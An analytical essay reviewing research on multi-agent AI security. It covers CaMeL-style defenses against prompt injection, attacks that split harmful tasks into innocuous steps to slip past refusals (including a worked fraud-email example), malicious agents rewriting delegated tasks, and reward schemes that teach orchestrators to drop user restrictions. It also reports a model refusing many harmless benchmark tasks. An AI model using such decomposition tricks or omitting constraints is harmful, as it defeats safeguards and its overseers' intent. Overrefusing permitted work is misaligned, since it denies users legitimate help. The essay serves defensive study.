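CaMeL makes agents worse at their work. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed without an attack. The second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out 29 of its 141 tasks because the data they needed didn't exist.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi |
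|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in score from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL as modest. That description fits the two strongest models on AssetOpsBench, where the drop averages less than one percentage point, better than it fits GPT-4.1, which lost another 16 points there. They note that the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap for every model, but intervals can overlap when a difference is real, and GPT-4.1's drop is about 2.5 times its standard error.

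With multi-CaMeL, the share of MultiAgentDojo tasks that GPT-5.5 completed fell from 86.6% to 66.0%, a loss of nearly a quarter. No attack in the benchmark had succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without the defense. Multi-CaMeL could still be worthwhile for a system that handles payments, where one unfamiliar attack might do serious damage, but it would be hard to justify for a system that only searches public documents.

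Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary orchestrator can add a step when a tool's result shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL planner can't unless it anticipated the need. That flexibility also lets a false error message take over an ordinary orchestrator, so a design that removes the flexibility to prevent this will probably always fail some tasks. In other cases, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data because the planner never read the reply.

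Stronger models anticipate more of these problems, so the performance loss should shrink as models improve. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench. Because the planners had to write code for results they hadn't seen, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave them a description of the format of every tool's output. A company would have to write these descriptions for its own tools, but only once per tool.

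The completion rates may be too high. Peters-Gill and colleagues present the multi-CaMeL task about Dora and Eve as complete, but the planner wrote the feedback before any agent had visited the websites. It even praised the "clean design" of Dora's site. The planner could have asked the quarantined model to write the feedback from the page, but it instead wrote feedback that would suit any website and would have been of little use to a real user.

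The drawbacks would probably also be greater with CaMeL's policy checks switched on. Garby and colleagues report that enabling them halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking tests.

### Fable 5's refusals of harmless tasks

Claude Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues count refusals on 52 of the 97 tasks. They suggest that the model associates this benchmark with prompt injection and becomes cautious even when there is no attack. On the remaining 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL, which would mean that CaMeL reduces task completion only slightly.

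But Fable 5 can't have refused all 52 tasks in every condition. It completed 67 of the 97 tasks without CaMeL, including 26 of these 52. Perhaps a task counts as refused if the model refused it in any condition, or if any one of the agents did. Completions among the 52 fell from 26 to 14 with individual CaMeL and 13 with multi-CaMeL, so CaMeL itself may have caused some of the refusals, for instance because its prompts make an ordinary task look more suspicious. If so, leaving out the refused tasks understates how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

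The refusals could also have lowered Fable 5's attack success rate of 1.5%, since a model that refuses the whole task won't carry out the attacker's part of it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity in benchmarks run by the testing company Vals AI.

### Other ways to separate data from instructions

CaMeL is one form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and limits where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible version from Microsoft called FIDES. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables, but the planner can open one. Once it does, the software treats everything in the planner's context as untrusted and blocks actions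 that the policy reserves for trusted contexts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies the planner's ability to open variables as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan can't depend on tool results.

FIDES can therefore handle some requests that CaMeL can't, such as reading a to-do list and then deciding what to do, as long as the resulting actions are harmless enough for an untrusted context. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded without them, so its security depends more on policies than CaMeL's control-flow integrity does. Costa and colleagues tested single agents. In a multi-agent version, an orchestrator that had opened an untrusted variable would have to attach the untrusted label to every instruction it wrote afterwards, or boundary laundering would return.

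Labels also give weaker protection when a language model assigns them. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying et al., 2026) uses a model to label the risks in a request and ordinary software to carry the labels between agents. The software applies its rules consistently, but it can't act on a risk that the model failed to label. On four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the average share of ordinary tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. When Dai and colleagues disguised the requests with known jailbreaking methods, the attack success rate rose to between 19% and 32%. These results aren't directly comparable with multi-CaMeL's, because SafeFlow also covers harmful requests from the user.

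Developers who don't need a general assistant have simpler options. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The six include the two-model design and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. In the most restrictive design, the agent only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data, so planted text can't change which tools it calls but can still change the content of an email it sends.

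The design closest to an orchestrator with subagents is map-reduce. Suppose a company wants to send this month's invoices to its accountants. A separate subagent with no dangerous tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a yes or a no before passing it to the orchestrator. A malicious file can still cause a wrong answer, but any instructions in it can't reach the orchestrator, which receives only the yes or no.

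This prevents boundary laundering without a special interpreter, and developers can do it today for any subagent whose answer is a number, a date or a choice from a list. In the staff-records system, the database agent could return one of the company's known departments instead of whatever text is in the field. The method doesn't work for summaries and other free text, which make up much of what subagents report. For those, a developer has to choose between a system like multi-CaMeL, which completes fewer tasks, and an orchestrator that reads the text and might obey instructions in it.

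## Whether splitting a harmful task hides the harm

CaMeL and similar designs keep untrusted data out of the plan, but they trust the user's request, so they don't help when the user asks for something harmful. The main protection left is that a model may refuse. A single agent has the whole request in its context when it decides whether to refuse. In a system with an orchestrator, most of the models that act never see the request, and each may receive an instruction too small to look harmful.

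### A refused request in four ordinary steps

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a browser agent to pose as a vendor and email a company manager to obtain sensitive project details. A single GPT-4o agent refuses. The same model then runs as an orchestrator with four subagents, which click, fill in forms, scroll and open pages.

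1. The orchestrator has the form-filling subagent enter the manager's address.
2. It has the same subagent enter a subject line.
3. It has the subagent enter the message, which asks for the project details ahead of a meeting.
4. It has the clicking subagent press "Send".

The subagents see only these instructions, not the user's request. A real vendor might well send such a message. This one is fraudulent because the sender isn't a vendor and the meeting is invented, but only the user's request reveals that. Only the orchestrator read that request, so it was the model best placed to refuse.

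As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, either the user or another agent can do the splitting. The difference matters for defence. When an orchestrator splits the task, one model has seen the whole request and could have refused it. When the user does, perhaps no model ever sees it. (Splitting may also weaken a system's ethical limits when the user means no harm, which is a separate problem.)

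### Thirteen designs in three environments

Hagag and colleagues adapted three existing misuse tests, with 100 harmful browser tasks, 160 harmful coding tasks and 44 harmful desktop tasks. They compared 13 designs: a single agent, three with an orchestrator and one executor (a subagent that holds all the tools), three stars with two to four specialists (subagents that each hold some of the tools), a chain, a mesh, and four variants in which agents see more of the history. None of the system prompts mentioned safety.

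Each run had one of four outcomes: the system refused during planning, refused after delegation, took some harmful action without finishing the task, or completed the harmful task. The table shows the percentages of GPT-4o runs for three of these, in the order planning refusal / execution refusal / harmful task completed. The remaining runs in each row ended in partial harm.

| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
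|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75 / 1 / 10 | 84.4 / 2.5 / 9.4 | 68.2 / 9.1 / 4.5 |
| One executor, general goal | 94 / 0 / 5 | 53.1 / 11.9 / 14.4 | 65.9 / 25.0 / 2.3 |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90 / 3 / 5 | 47.5 / 13.8 / 23.1 | 72.7 / 15.9 / 4.5 |
| One executor, step by step | 82 / 4 / 3 | 37.5 / 16.9 / 25.0 | 75.0 / 11.4 / 2.3 |
| Star, 2 specialists | 40 / 2 / 38 | 14.4 / 35.6 / 25.6 | 75.0 / 11.4 / 4.5 |
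| Star, 3 specialists | 43 / 5 / 27 | 13.8 / 38.8 / 23.8 | 70.5 / 22.7 / 6.8 |
| Star, 4 specialists | 45 / 2 / 31 | 25.6 / 31.9 / 17.5 | 63.6 / 20.5 / 9.1 |
| Chain, 4 specialists | 53 / 6 / 16 | 8.1 / 26.2 / 42.5 | 65.9 / 11.4 / 15.9 |
| Mesh, 4 specialists | 78 / 4 / 7 | 33.1 / 26.9 / 20.6 | 70.5 / 9.1 / 13.6 |
| Star, agents see own reasoning | 49 / 3 / 32 | 21.9 / 27.5 / 21.2 | 63.6 / 15.9 / 13.6 |
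| Star, shared memory | 46 / 2 / 33 | 24.4 / 25.0 / 23.8 | 63.6 / 22.7 / 9.1 |
| Mesh, agents see own reasoning | 76 / 6 / 11 | 38.1 / 25.0 / 19.4 | 68.2 / 11.4 / 15.9 |
| Mesh, shared memory | 76 / 4 / 8 | 31.9 / 31.9 / 15.0 | 65.9 / 9.1 / 18.2 |

In the browser tests, adding an orchestrator did not by itself increase the completion of harmful tasks. The single agent completed 10% of them, designs with one executor completed 3–5%, and designs with specialists completed 27–38%. In the coding tests, completion rose even with a single executor, from 9.4% to between 14% and 25%.

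Small differences in the table mean little. Language models judged the outcomes. After a first round of corrections, the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of the judgements. They fixed those, but similar errors probably remain in the logs they didn't check. On the desktop, each task accounts for 2.3 percentage points, so the gap between the single agent and the chain is five tasks.

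Hagag and colleagues also emphasise that the browser specialists completed more harmless tasks than the single agent (95–98% against 92.9%). That is a difference of one or two tasks out of 42. In the coding tests, specialists completed fewer harmless tasks than the single agent (38–48% against 58%). Even so, a developer who tested the browser system only on ordinary work would have seen no sign of the extra risk.

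### The orchestrator saw everything and still refused less

Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise in the browser tests to fragmentation, which weakens the signs of harm that each agent sees. That explains why the subagents rarely refused, but not why the orchestrator refused less often than the single agent. Both had the user's full request, yet planning refusals fell from 75% to between 40% and 45%.

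Most of the increase in completed tasks comes from this drop in refusals. The single agent let 25 of 100 tasks past planning and completed 10 of them, or 40%. The star with four specialists let 55 past and completed 31, or 56%. If its orchestrator had refused 75 tasks, as the single agent did, and the system had completed 56% of the rest, it would have completed about 14 instead of 31. This estimate is rough because the extra tasks that got through may have differed from the others.

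One possible reason is the orchestrator's prompt. The single agent's prompt includes an action for sending the user a message, which the agent can use to refuse. The browser orchestrator's prompt calls for a thought, the name of a specialist and an instruction, or a statement that the work is done, and it includes no option to decline. GPT-4o still refused almost half of the tasks under that prompt, but the format may have discouraged refusal.

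*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on harmful tasks, and neither model ever refused by default. With a separate step for reasoning about safety and refusal as an explicit action, both models refused over 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones. The paper tested the two changes together, so we can't tell which had more effect. Both would be easy to add to an orchestrator.

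Subagents can also catch harm if their piece of the work is large enough. With two specialists, the coding subagents refused about 42% of the tasks that got past planning, while the browser subagents refused about 3%. A subagent that has to write a malicious function can often recognise it, but one that has to click a numbered element on a page has almost no evidence of the harm.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found a similar loss in a system with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Claude 4.5 Sonnet operating the screen. When Claude refused a task while working alone, it almost always did so at the first step. As a subagent, it saw only a fragment of the task at that step, while GPT-5 had the full request, and it almost never refused.

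### The ranking of star, chain and mesh reverses

With GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest layout in the browser tests (31%), ahead of the chain (16%) and the mesh (7%). In the coding tests, the chain was the riskiest (42.5%), followed by the mesh (20.6%) and the star (17.5%). The mesh and the star differed by only 5 of the 160 coding tasks, which could be noise, but the chain's lead is too large to be noise.

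Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because each agent could see the goal and refuse independently. The coding chain always ran from design to code to review to testing. A harmful request that has passed through a designer looks like an ordinary specification to the next agent, and the designer only has to describe an approach. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

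Showing subagents the full history mostly didn't help, although it should have if they fail to refuse because they can't see enough. Compared with private memory, shared memory raised harmful completion in four of the six combinations of layout and environment, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in the coding mesh. Most of these changes are within noise, so they are better evidence that shared memory isn't a reliable defence than that it makes things worse. In the browser star, execution refusals stayed at 2% even though the specialists could see every agent's actions and reasoning. Perhaps a subagent that joins a task already under way assumes that somebody has approved it.

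### How newer models did

The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Single agent | One executor | Star with specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0–3 | 1–3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0–5 | 2–3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0–2 | 1–7 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3–5 | 27–38 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11–23 | 34–40 | 21 | 20 |
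| Llama 70B | 27 | 29–34 | 35–42 | 26 | 36 |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks in every browser design and at most 1.2% in every coding design. It completed more on the desktop, 11.4% when working alone and up to 15.9% with one executor, a difference of two tasks.

Completion rates also leave out some partial harm. When GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed browser plan for one executor, planning refusals fell to 61%. The system took at least one harmful action in 28% of tasks, compared with 3% for the single agent. It completed only 3% of the tasks, but an attacker may not need the last step.

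In Hagag and colleagues' tests with specialist subagents, GPT-5.4's orchestrator saw the full request and refused 91–97% of browser tasks, so few fragments reached a subagent. These figures show that a cautious orchestrator protects the system. They don't support the paper's conclusion that models with stronger safety training detect harmful intent from partial context. Tests in which the user splits the task address how such models respond to fragments alone.

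### When a refusal doesn't stop the system

An orchestrator's refusal helps only if the work then stops. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o in several agent frameworks on four sets of harmful tasks. They recorded which component objected in each run and whether the system continued anyway.

One system built with OpenAI's toolkit was tested on Agent Security Bench with harmful instructions placed inside otherwise ordinary requests. The planner refused or gave a warning in 43.6% of runs, but the system continued anyway. In about 35% of runs, the planner didn't object and no subagent stopped the work, yet the system completed the attack in 70.7% of runs. So in roughly a third of all runs, the attack must have succeeded after the planner had objected.

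When a planner refuses a harmful task, the framework's code determines whether the run stops. Magentic-One has no rule to halt if the planner declines to write a plan, so it calls the subagents anyway. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, the planner stopped 3.5% of Magentic-One's runs and subagents stopped 52.0%. In LangGraph, the planner stopped 78.7% of runs on the same tasks with the same model. Magentic-One's subagents caught many of the requests only because they were explicit enough to recognise as harmful even in pieces. Systems overrode a subagent's refusal less often, in under 5% of runs.

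Arora and colleagues also say that Magentic-One's very small instructions, such as "click button", hide harm from its subagents. Their results on SafeArena, which tests misuse of websites, support this less clearly. Magentic-One's subagents stopped about 31% of the runs that reached them, and LangGraph's, which receive larger subtasks, stopped about 34%. The planners differed far more, with Magentic-One's stopping 3% of runs and LangGraph's stopping 52%. Small instructions could still hide some harm, because LangGraph's subagents may have faced subtler tasks after its planner stopped the obvious ones.

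The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each system fully completed.

| Tests | Single agent | Magentic-One, star | LangGraph, star | Swarm, no orchestrator | LangGraph, no orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode (harmful code) | 62.5 | 83.7 | 52.8 | 73.0 | 24.5 |
| Agent Security Bench | 81.5 | 92.5 | 75.6 | 99.0 | 84.0 |
| SafeArena | 46.0 | 33.6 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| AgentHarm | 57.3 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 65.9 | 27.6 |

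The LangGraph star completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent on all four sets, which doesn't fit a general claim that splitting tasks makes misuse easier. But a low completion rate can also come from incompetence. On RedCode, the star refused fewer tasks than the single agent (12% against 28%), and it completed fewer only because it more often took harmful actions and then failed (35% of runs against 10%).

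### When the user splits the task

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the idea of getting around refusals by splitting a task across models. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A user can give the hard part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy part to a weaker model that doesn't. The capable model then contributes to the harm without producing anything harmful.

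In the main test by Jones and colleagues, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2%. To check whether splitting the task was enough, they also had each model do both parts itself. Splitting wasn't enough for these two models, because Claude 3 Opus still never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded in only 3% of cases. The attack needed both Claude 3 Opus's coding ability and Llama 2 70B's compliance with the harmful part of the task.

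In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) test a version that needs only one model. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful office tasks, such as tampering with records or stealing data, in which every step can look harmless. They gave each agent the whole task, then the same task split into about six requests, clearing the conversation after each one. Changes to files and databases remained, so the work could accumulate even though the agent remembered none of it. This setup imitates a user who sends each request from a different account.

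| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

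A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its parts. Three safety filters that checked each part in isolation labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. If these labels were independent, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one suspicious part (1 − 0.97⁶). That is close to the refusal rates of the two newest closed models, so they may have refused mainly when a single part looked suspicious, without recognizing the larger plan.

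Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than smaller related models. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on reading the logs, but refusals also explain much of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and its refusal rate was 11 points higher. A real attacker could reword a refused part and try again, which the experiment didn't allow.

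In these tests, the user did the planning and there was no orchestrator. The results therefore don't measure the risk of an orchestrator, and a better one or a different layout would not have changed them. They show what happens when nobody who sees the whole request would refuse it. An attacker can get the same result by running a compliant orchestrator privately and sending only the subtasks to a company's model. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code. A company can respond by looking for patterns across requests and accounts, as *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes.

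### Delegation without an orchestrator

If so much depends on the orchestrator, a developer might remove it. In hop-by-hop delegation, an agent does the part of a task it can handle, describes what remains, and chooses the next agent, so no agent holds a complete plan. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., November 2026) studied the security of this arrangement using a system called AgentNet. The attacker in the study is a malicious agent inside the system, not the user, but the results show how removing the orchestrator affects the agents' view of the whole task.

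Four agents, one of them randomly chosen to be malicious, had to pool facts because no single agent held them all. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the system normally solved 91% of the tasks. When the malicious agent rewrote the user's task before passing it on, every run that reached that agent ended in a wrong answer. About 69% of runs reached it, so the attack made the system fail roughly 69% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Other attacks made the agents read up to 7.7 times as much text or extracted 94% of the relevant past tasks from another agent's memory.

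Removing the orchestrator spreads its power among the agents. Each agent in turn decides what the rest of the task is and who does it, so any of them can misdirect everything downstream. An attacker then has several targets rather than a single obvious one, and compromising any of them may be enough. Laws and colleagues didn't run the same attacks on a system with an orchestrator, so we can't say which design is safer.

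Laws and colleagues offer a way to recover the view lost when a task is split. Each agent signs its message and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. After the task, an auditor reads the whole chain and assigns blame. On average, the agents it blamed included the malicious one in 98% of cases. Its precision was 83%, because for some attacks it could only narrow the blame to two agents. However, the auditor knew that exactly one agent was malicious, and Laws and colleagues report no results for chains without an attack, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The audit also comes after the harm, whereas an orchestrator can refuse before anything happens.

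Hop-by-hop delegation may help stop harmful requests. In AgentNet, the original request travels with the work, so every agent could recognise it and refuse. The benefit depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose four agents each have an independent 30% chance of refusing. If one refusal ends the task, the system stops 76% of harmful requests (1 − 0.7⁴). If the work moves to another agent until someone accepts, it stops only 0.8% (0.3⁴). Agents running on the same model will also tend to miss the same things, which reduces the benefit of having several.

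Safety results for systems without an orchestrator are mixed. The mesh was the safest layout for GPT-4o in the browser tests but not in the coding tests. In Arora and colleagues' AgentHarm tests, Swarm completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, and LangGraph without an orchestrator completed fewer. Results on ordinary performance are also mixed. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) notes that AgentNet beat centrally coordinated systems on mathematics, logic and function-calling tests, while in a study of robot teams the decentralised design had the lowest success rate and hybrids had the highest.

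### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, warns that a design change often alters the layout, shared memory, permissions and oversight at once, and recommends changing one at a time where possible. It also distinguishes harm that would occur without any interaction between agents from harm that interaction increases or creates. A high attack success rate in a multi-agent system can't distinguish these cases unless it is compared with the rate for a matching single agent.

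Hagag and colleagues kept the model, the harmful tasks and the scoring fixed, which is more than most studies do. But going from a single agent to a star of specialists changed the prompt, the tools each agent had, the context it saw and the stated ways to end a task. A fair comparison would use one model throughout, give both systems the same total set of tools and an equally clear way to refuse, and treat a refusal as final in both. If GPT-5 is the orchestrator and Claude runs the specialists, comparing that system with Claude alone mixes the effect of splitting the task with the difference between the models.

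The computing budget also matters because a system with more turns has more chances to recover from an error and finish a harmful task. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on reasoning tasks when both had the same number of thinking tokens. In budget-matched comparisons, *PACE* (2026) reports average differences of a few percentage points, in both directions. Researchers should therefore also run harmless tasks of similar difficulty, as Hagag and colleagues did, to distinguish a safe system from an incapable one.

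Tests need to score an agent's whole run. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that some agents accept a harmful task at the first step but refuse partway through, so scoring only the first step undercounts refusals. If a test scored only the final outcome, it would miss the tasks that GPT-5.4 partly completed.

Two further experiments would help to separate the causes. In the first, the orchestrator would copy the user's full request into every subagent's instruction, with everything else unchanged. If the subagents then refused more often, the cause would be that they couldn't see the full request before. In the second, a single agent would receive the orchestrator's prompt and choose between the same narrow actions. If it refused as rarely as the orchestrator did, the prompt would be the cause, and developers could fix much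 of the problem without changing the multi-agent layout.

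## Whether a system of narrow components stays aligned

Dividing a task can also lead to harm that neither the user nor an attacker wanted. Suppose a company gives an ordinary business goal to a team of models, each trained to be aligned, meaning that it pursues what people intend and follows their rules. The team might still produce a plan that each model would have rejected on its own. There is an older argument for the opposite view, that a system of limited parts is easier to keep aligned than one general agent.

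### The case for bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to the fear of a single superintelligent agent that improves itself and pursues an open-ended goal. It proposes that AI could reach the same abilities through a growing collection of services, each with a limited task such as translation or engineering design. A translation service, for example, finishes its task when it returns the translated text. Deep knowledge of chemistry or history would make it a better translator without giving it plans beyond the translation.

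The argument depends first on each component having a narrow task. If developers optimise a system for one task and penalise it for the computing power it uses, they tend to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. If the objective also counts only nearby and short-term effects, training doesn't reward plans for their distant effects.

The second condition is limited duration. A service whose task ends with each request gains nothing from gathering resources for later. Drexler also separates learning from use, so developers can test a fixed version before releasing it.

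The third is that people can see what passes between the components. Developers can control what information each component receives, even though nobody may understand what happens inside a neural network, and a component can't pass on information it never had. Developers can also watch which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery. If it called another service for instructions on making a nerve poison, a monitor could raise the alarm.

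Separate components also let developers use one system to criticise another's proposals. Drexler argues that such a collection needn't behave like one agent with one goal, because its parts can compete and disagree.

This reasoning about future systems was based on the AI of 2016 to 2018, when a translation program could only translate. The subagents in today's products are mostly general models with a narrow instruction and a short list of tools. The database agent in the staff-records system could also write poetry or follow an attacker's instructions. Software and permissions limited what it did, so the part of Drexler's argument about training barely applies to it.

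The other two conditions fit these systems better. Most subagents start with a fresh context and stop after reporting. They also write to one another in plain English, which is easier to monitor than the opaque signals Drexler expected. But a readable report can still omit a crucial fact, as Haiku 4.5's reports on forged records often did.

### Pressure towards larger and freer parts

Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

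One difficulty is that some tasks are hard to divide. To write comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and update it continually, and it isn't obvious how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to a "writing" service. Ngo accepts that an AI might consist of modules, but objects to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify or understand, because systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to perform better.

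The evidence since then is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that dividing the work hurt performance on a planning game but helped on financial analysis, where the parts were fairly independent. Drexler cites a 2017 translation system as a sign that specialisation is natural. In that system, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialise during training. But they specialised in peculiar patterns of grammar and meaning rather than in jobs a person would have assigned, so the example also partly supports Ngo.

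In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that commercial pressure will push "tool AI", which only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, towards taking action itself. Drexler's services are a wider category, since some of them already act, but the same pressures apply to them.

One pressure is speed, because if people account for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast AI can only double its speed. Human involvement also becomes a greater disadvantage as AI improves. Suppose a task takes an hour, including six minutes for a person's approvals. If the agents become ten times faster, their 54 minutes shrink to 5.4, and the approvals take more than half of the total. Gwern gives the example of chess, where people at first improved the play of the programs they worked with, but by around 2007 were increasingly losing games through their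 own mistakes.

The other pressure is quality. A system that can choose what to look up, how long to think and what to try next should give better answers than one that can't. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It concerns only performance, though, and a system with more options can also do more harm.

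Some of what Gwern predicted has happened. OpenAI's products now delegate more freely than Codex did at first, and CaMeL completes fewer tasks because it restricts what its agents can do. But a system can have more freedom to act without having goals of its own.

Drexler argued that people need not hand strategic decisions over to AI. Speed matters in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but strategy depends more on quality, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options. This is convincing for a company's annual plan, but an orchestrator makes many small choices about which agents to ask and what to tell them. These are closer to what Drexler calls tactical decisions, so even by his argument people would probably leave them to the orchestrator.

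### The part that is hardest to bound

Someone or something has to combine the services, and Drexler counts this coordination as one of the services AI would provide. He accepts that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. Connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, a possibility Drexler says needs more study.

Ngo argues that a service that combines others to perform any new task would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also have to run for as long as its plans did, so that it could monitor them. If this service, which Ngo calls an overseer, had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. An overseer does essentially the same job as an orchestrator.

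The orchestrator's task in the staff-records system is neither narrow nor especially short, since the orchestrator has to interpret the user's request and keep track of the goal until the work is done. The exchanges between the parts are still visible, but the orchestrator writes half of them. Someone who reads the instruction "email this total to Dana" can't tell from it whether Dana should have the total.

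Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services. For example, one could interpret the request, another could assign the work, and a third could check the plan against the request. The dispute would then be about whether such a divided overseer could compete with a single one. PlanFlip's planner and checker were a limited version of this division, but both ran on the same model, so they didn't provide the independent criticism Drexler had in mind.

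If both kinds of superintelligence existed, Ngo would still expect one made of services to be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe. But Ngo worries that people would eventually build unified agents anyway, and that these would overtake the safer kind.

### Rewarding the team's final result

An orchestrator's way of delegating can come from its prompt, from its general training, or from training on delegation itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version for a team, the only score is for the final result. Every choice in a run then receives the same credit:

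credit = R − b

Here R is the run's score and b is the average score of the attempts at that task. The orchestrator is penalised for good instructions in failed runs and rewarded for bad ones in successful runs. These errors should partly cancel out over many runs, but the signal is weak because a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information about all the steps in a run, even if there are 4,000 of them.

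Zhang describes two related difficulties in assigning credit. When every part of a team gets equal credit, the signal is too diffuse to show which part earned it. The final score also can't show whether starting a particular subagent was a good decision, because the run might have succeeded without it. To find out, a developer would have to compare runs that differ only in that decision. Such comparisons are rare for individual messages. In Zhang's pool of 84 papers and systems, 23 have a reward or credit signal for each agent, eight have one for the orchestrator and two have one for messages. Of those two, only one estimates what would have happened if a message had been different.

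More runs can reduce the noise, but they can't correct a score that omits something people care about. Suppose a user asks for a software change and says not to alter customer records. During training, the orchestrator tells its subagents about this restriction in half of its runs. The restriction makes the work harder, so 60% of those runs pass the tests, compared with 80% of the others. Measured against the 70% average, the runs that include the restriction receive an average credit of −0.1 and the others receive +0.1, so training teaches the orchestrator to leave it out.

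The result changes if the score also checks the records. If half of the otherwise successful runs without the restriction altered the records, only 40% of all unrestricted runs would pass. The average would be 50%, and relaying the restriction would earn +0.1. The two cases use the same training method and differ only in scoring.

An orchestrator could learn to avoid refusals in the same way. If a subagent's refusal usually makes the task fail, training would favour instructions that the subagent accepts, including ones that omit the details that would have made it refuse. Rewarding delegation itself carries similar risks. According to Zhang, some methods reward the speed gained from parallel work, or how well the orchestrator splits a task and combines the results. A reward for parallel work alone could encourage an orchestrator to start subagents that have nothing useful to do.

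Single agents trained on final results can also learn bad habits. When an agent delegates, the habit can be leaving something out of an instruction, and the subagent can't detect the omission.

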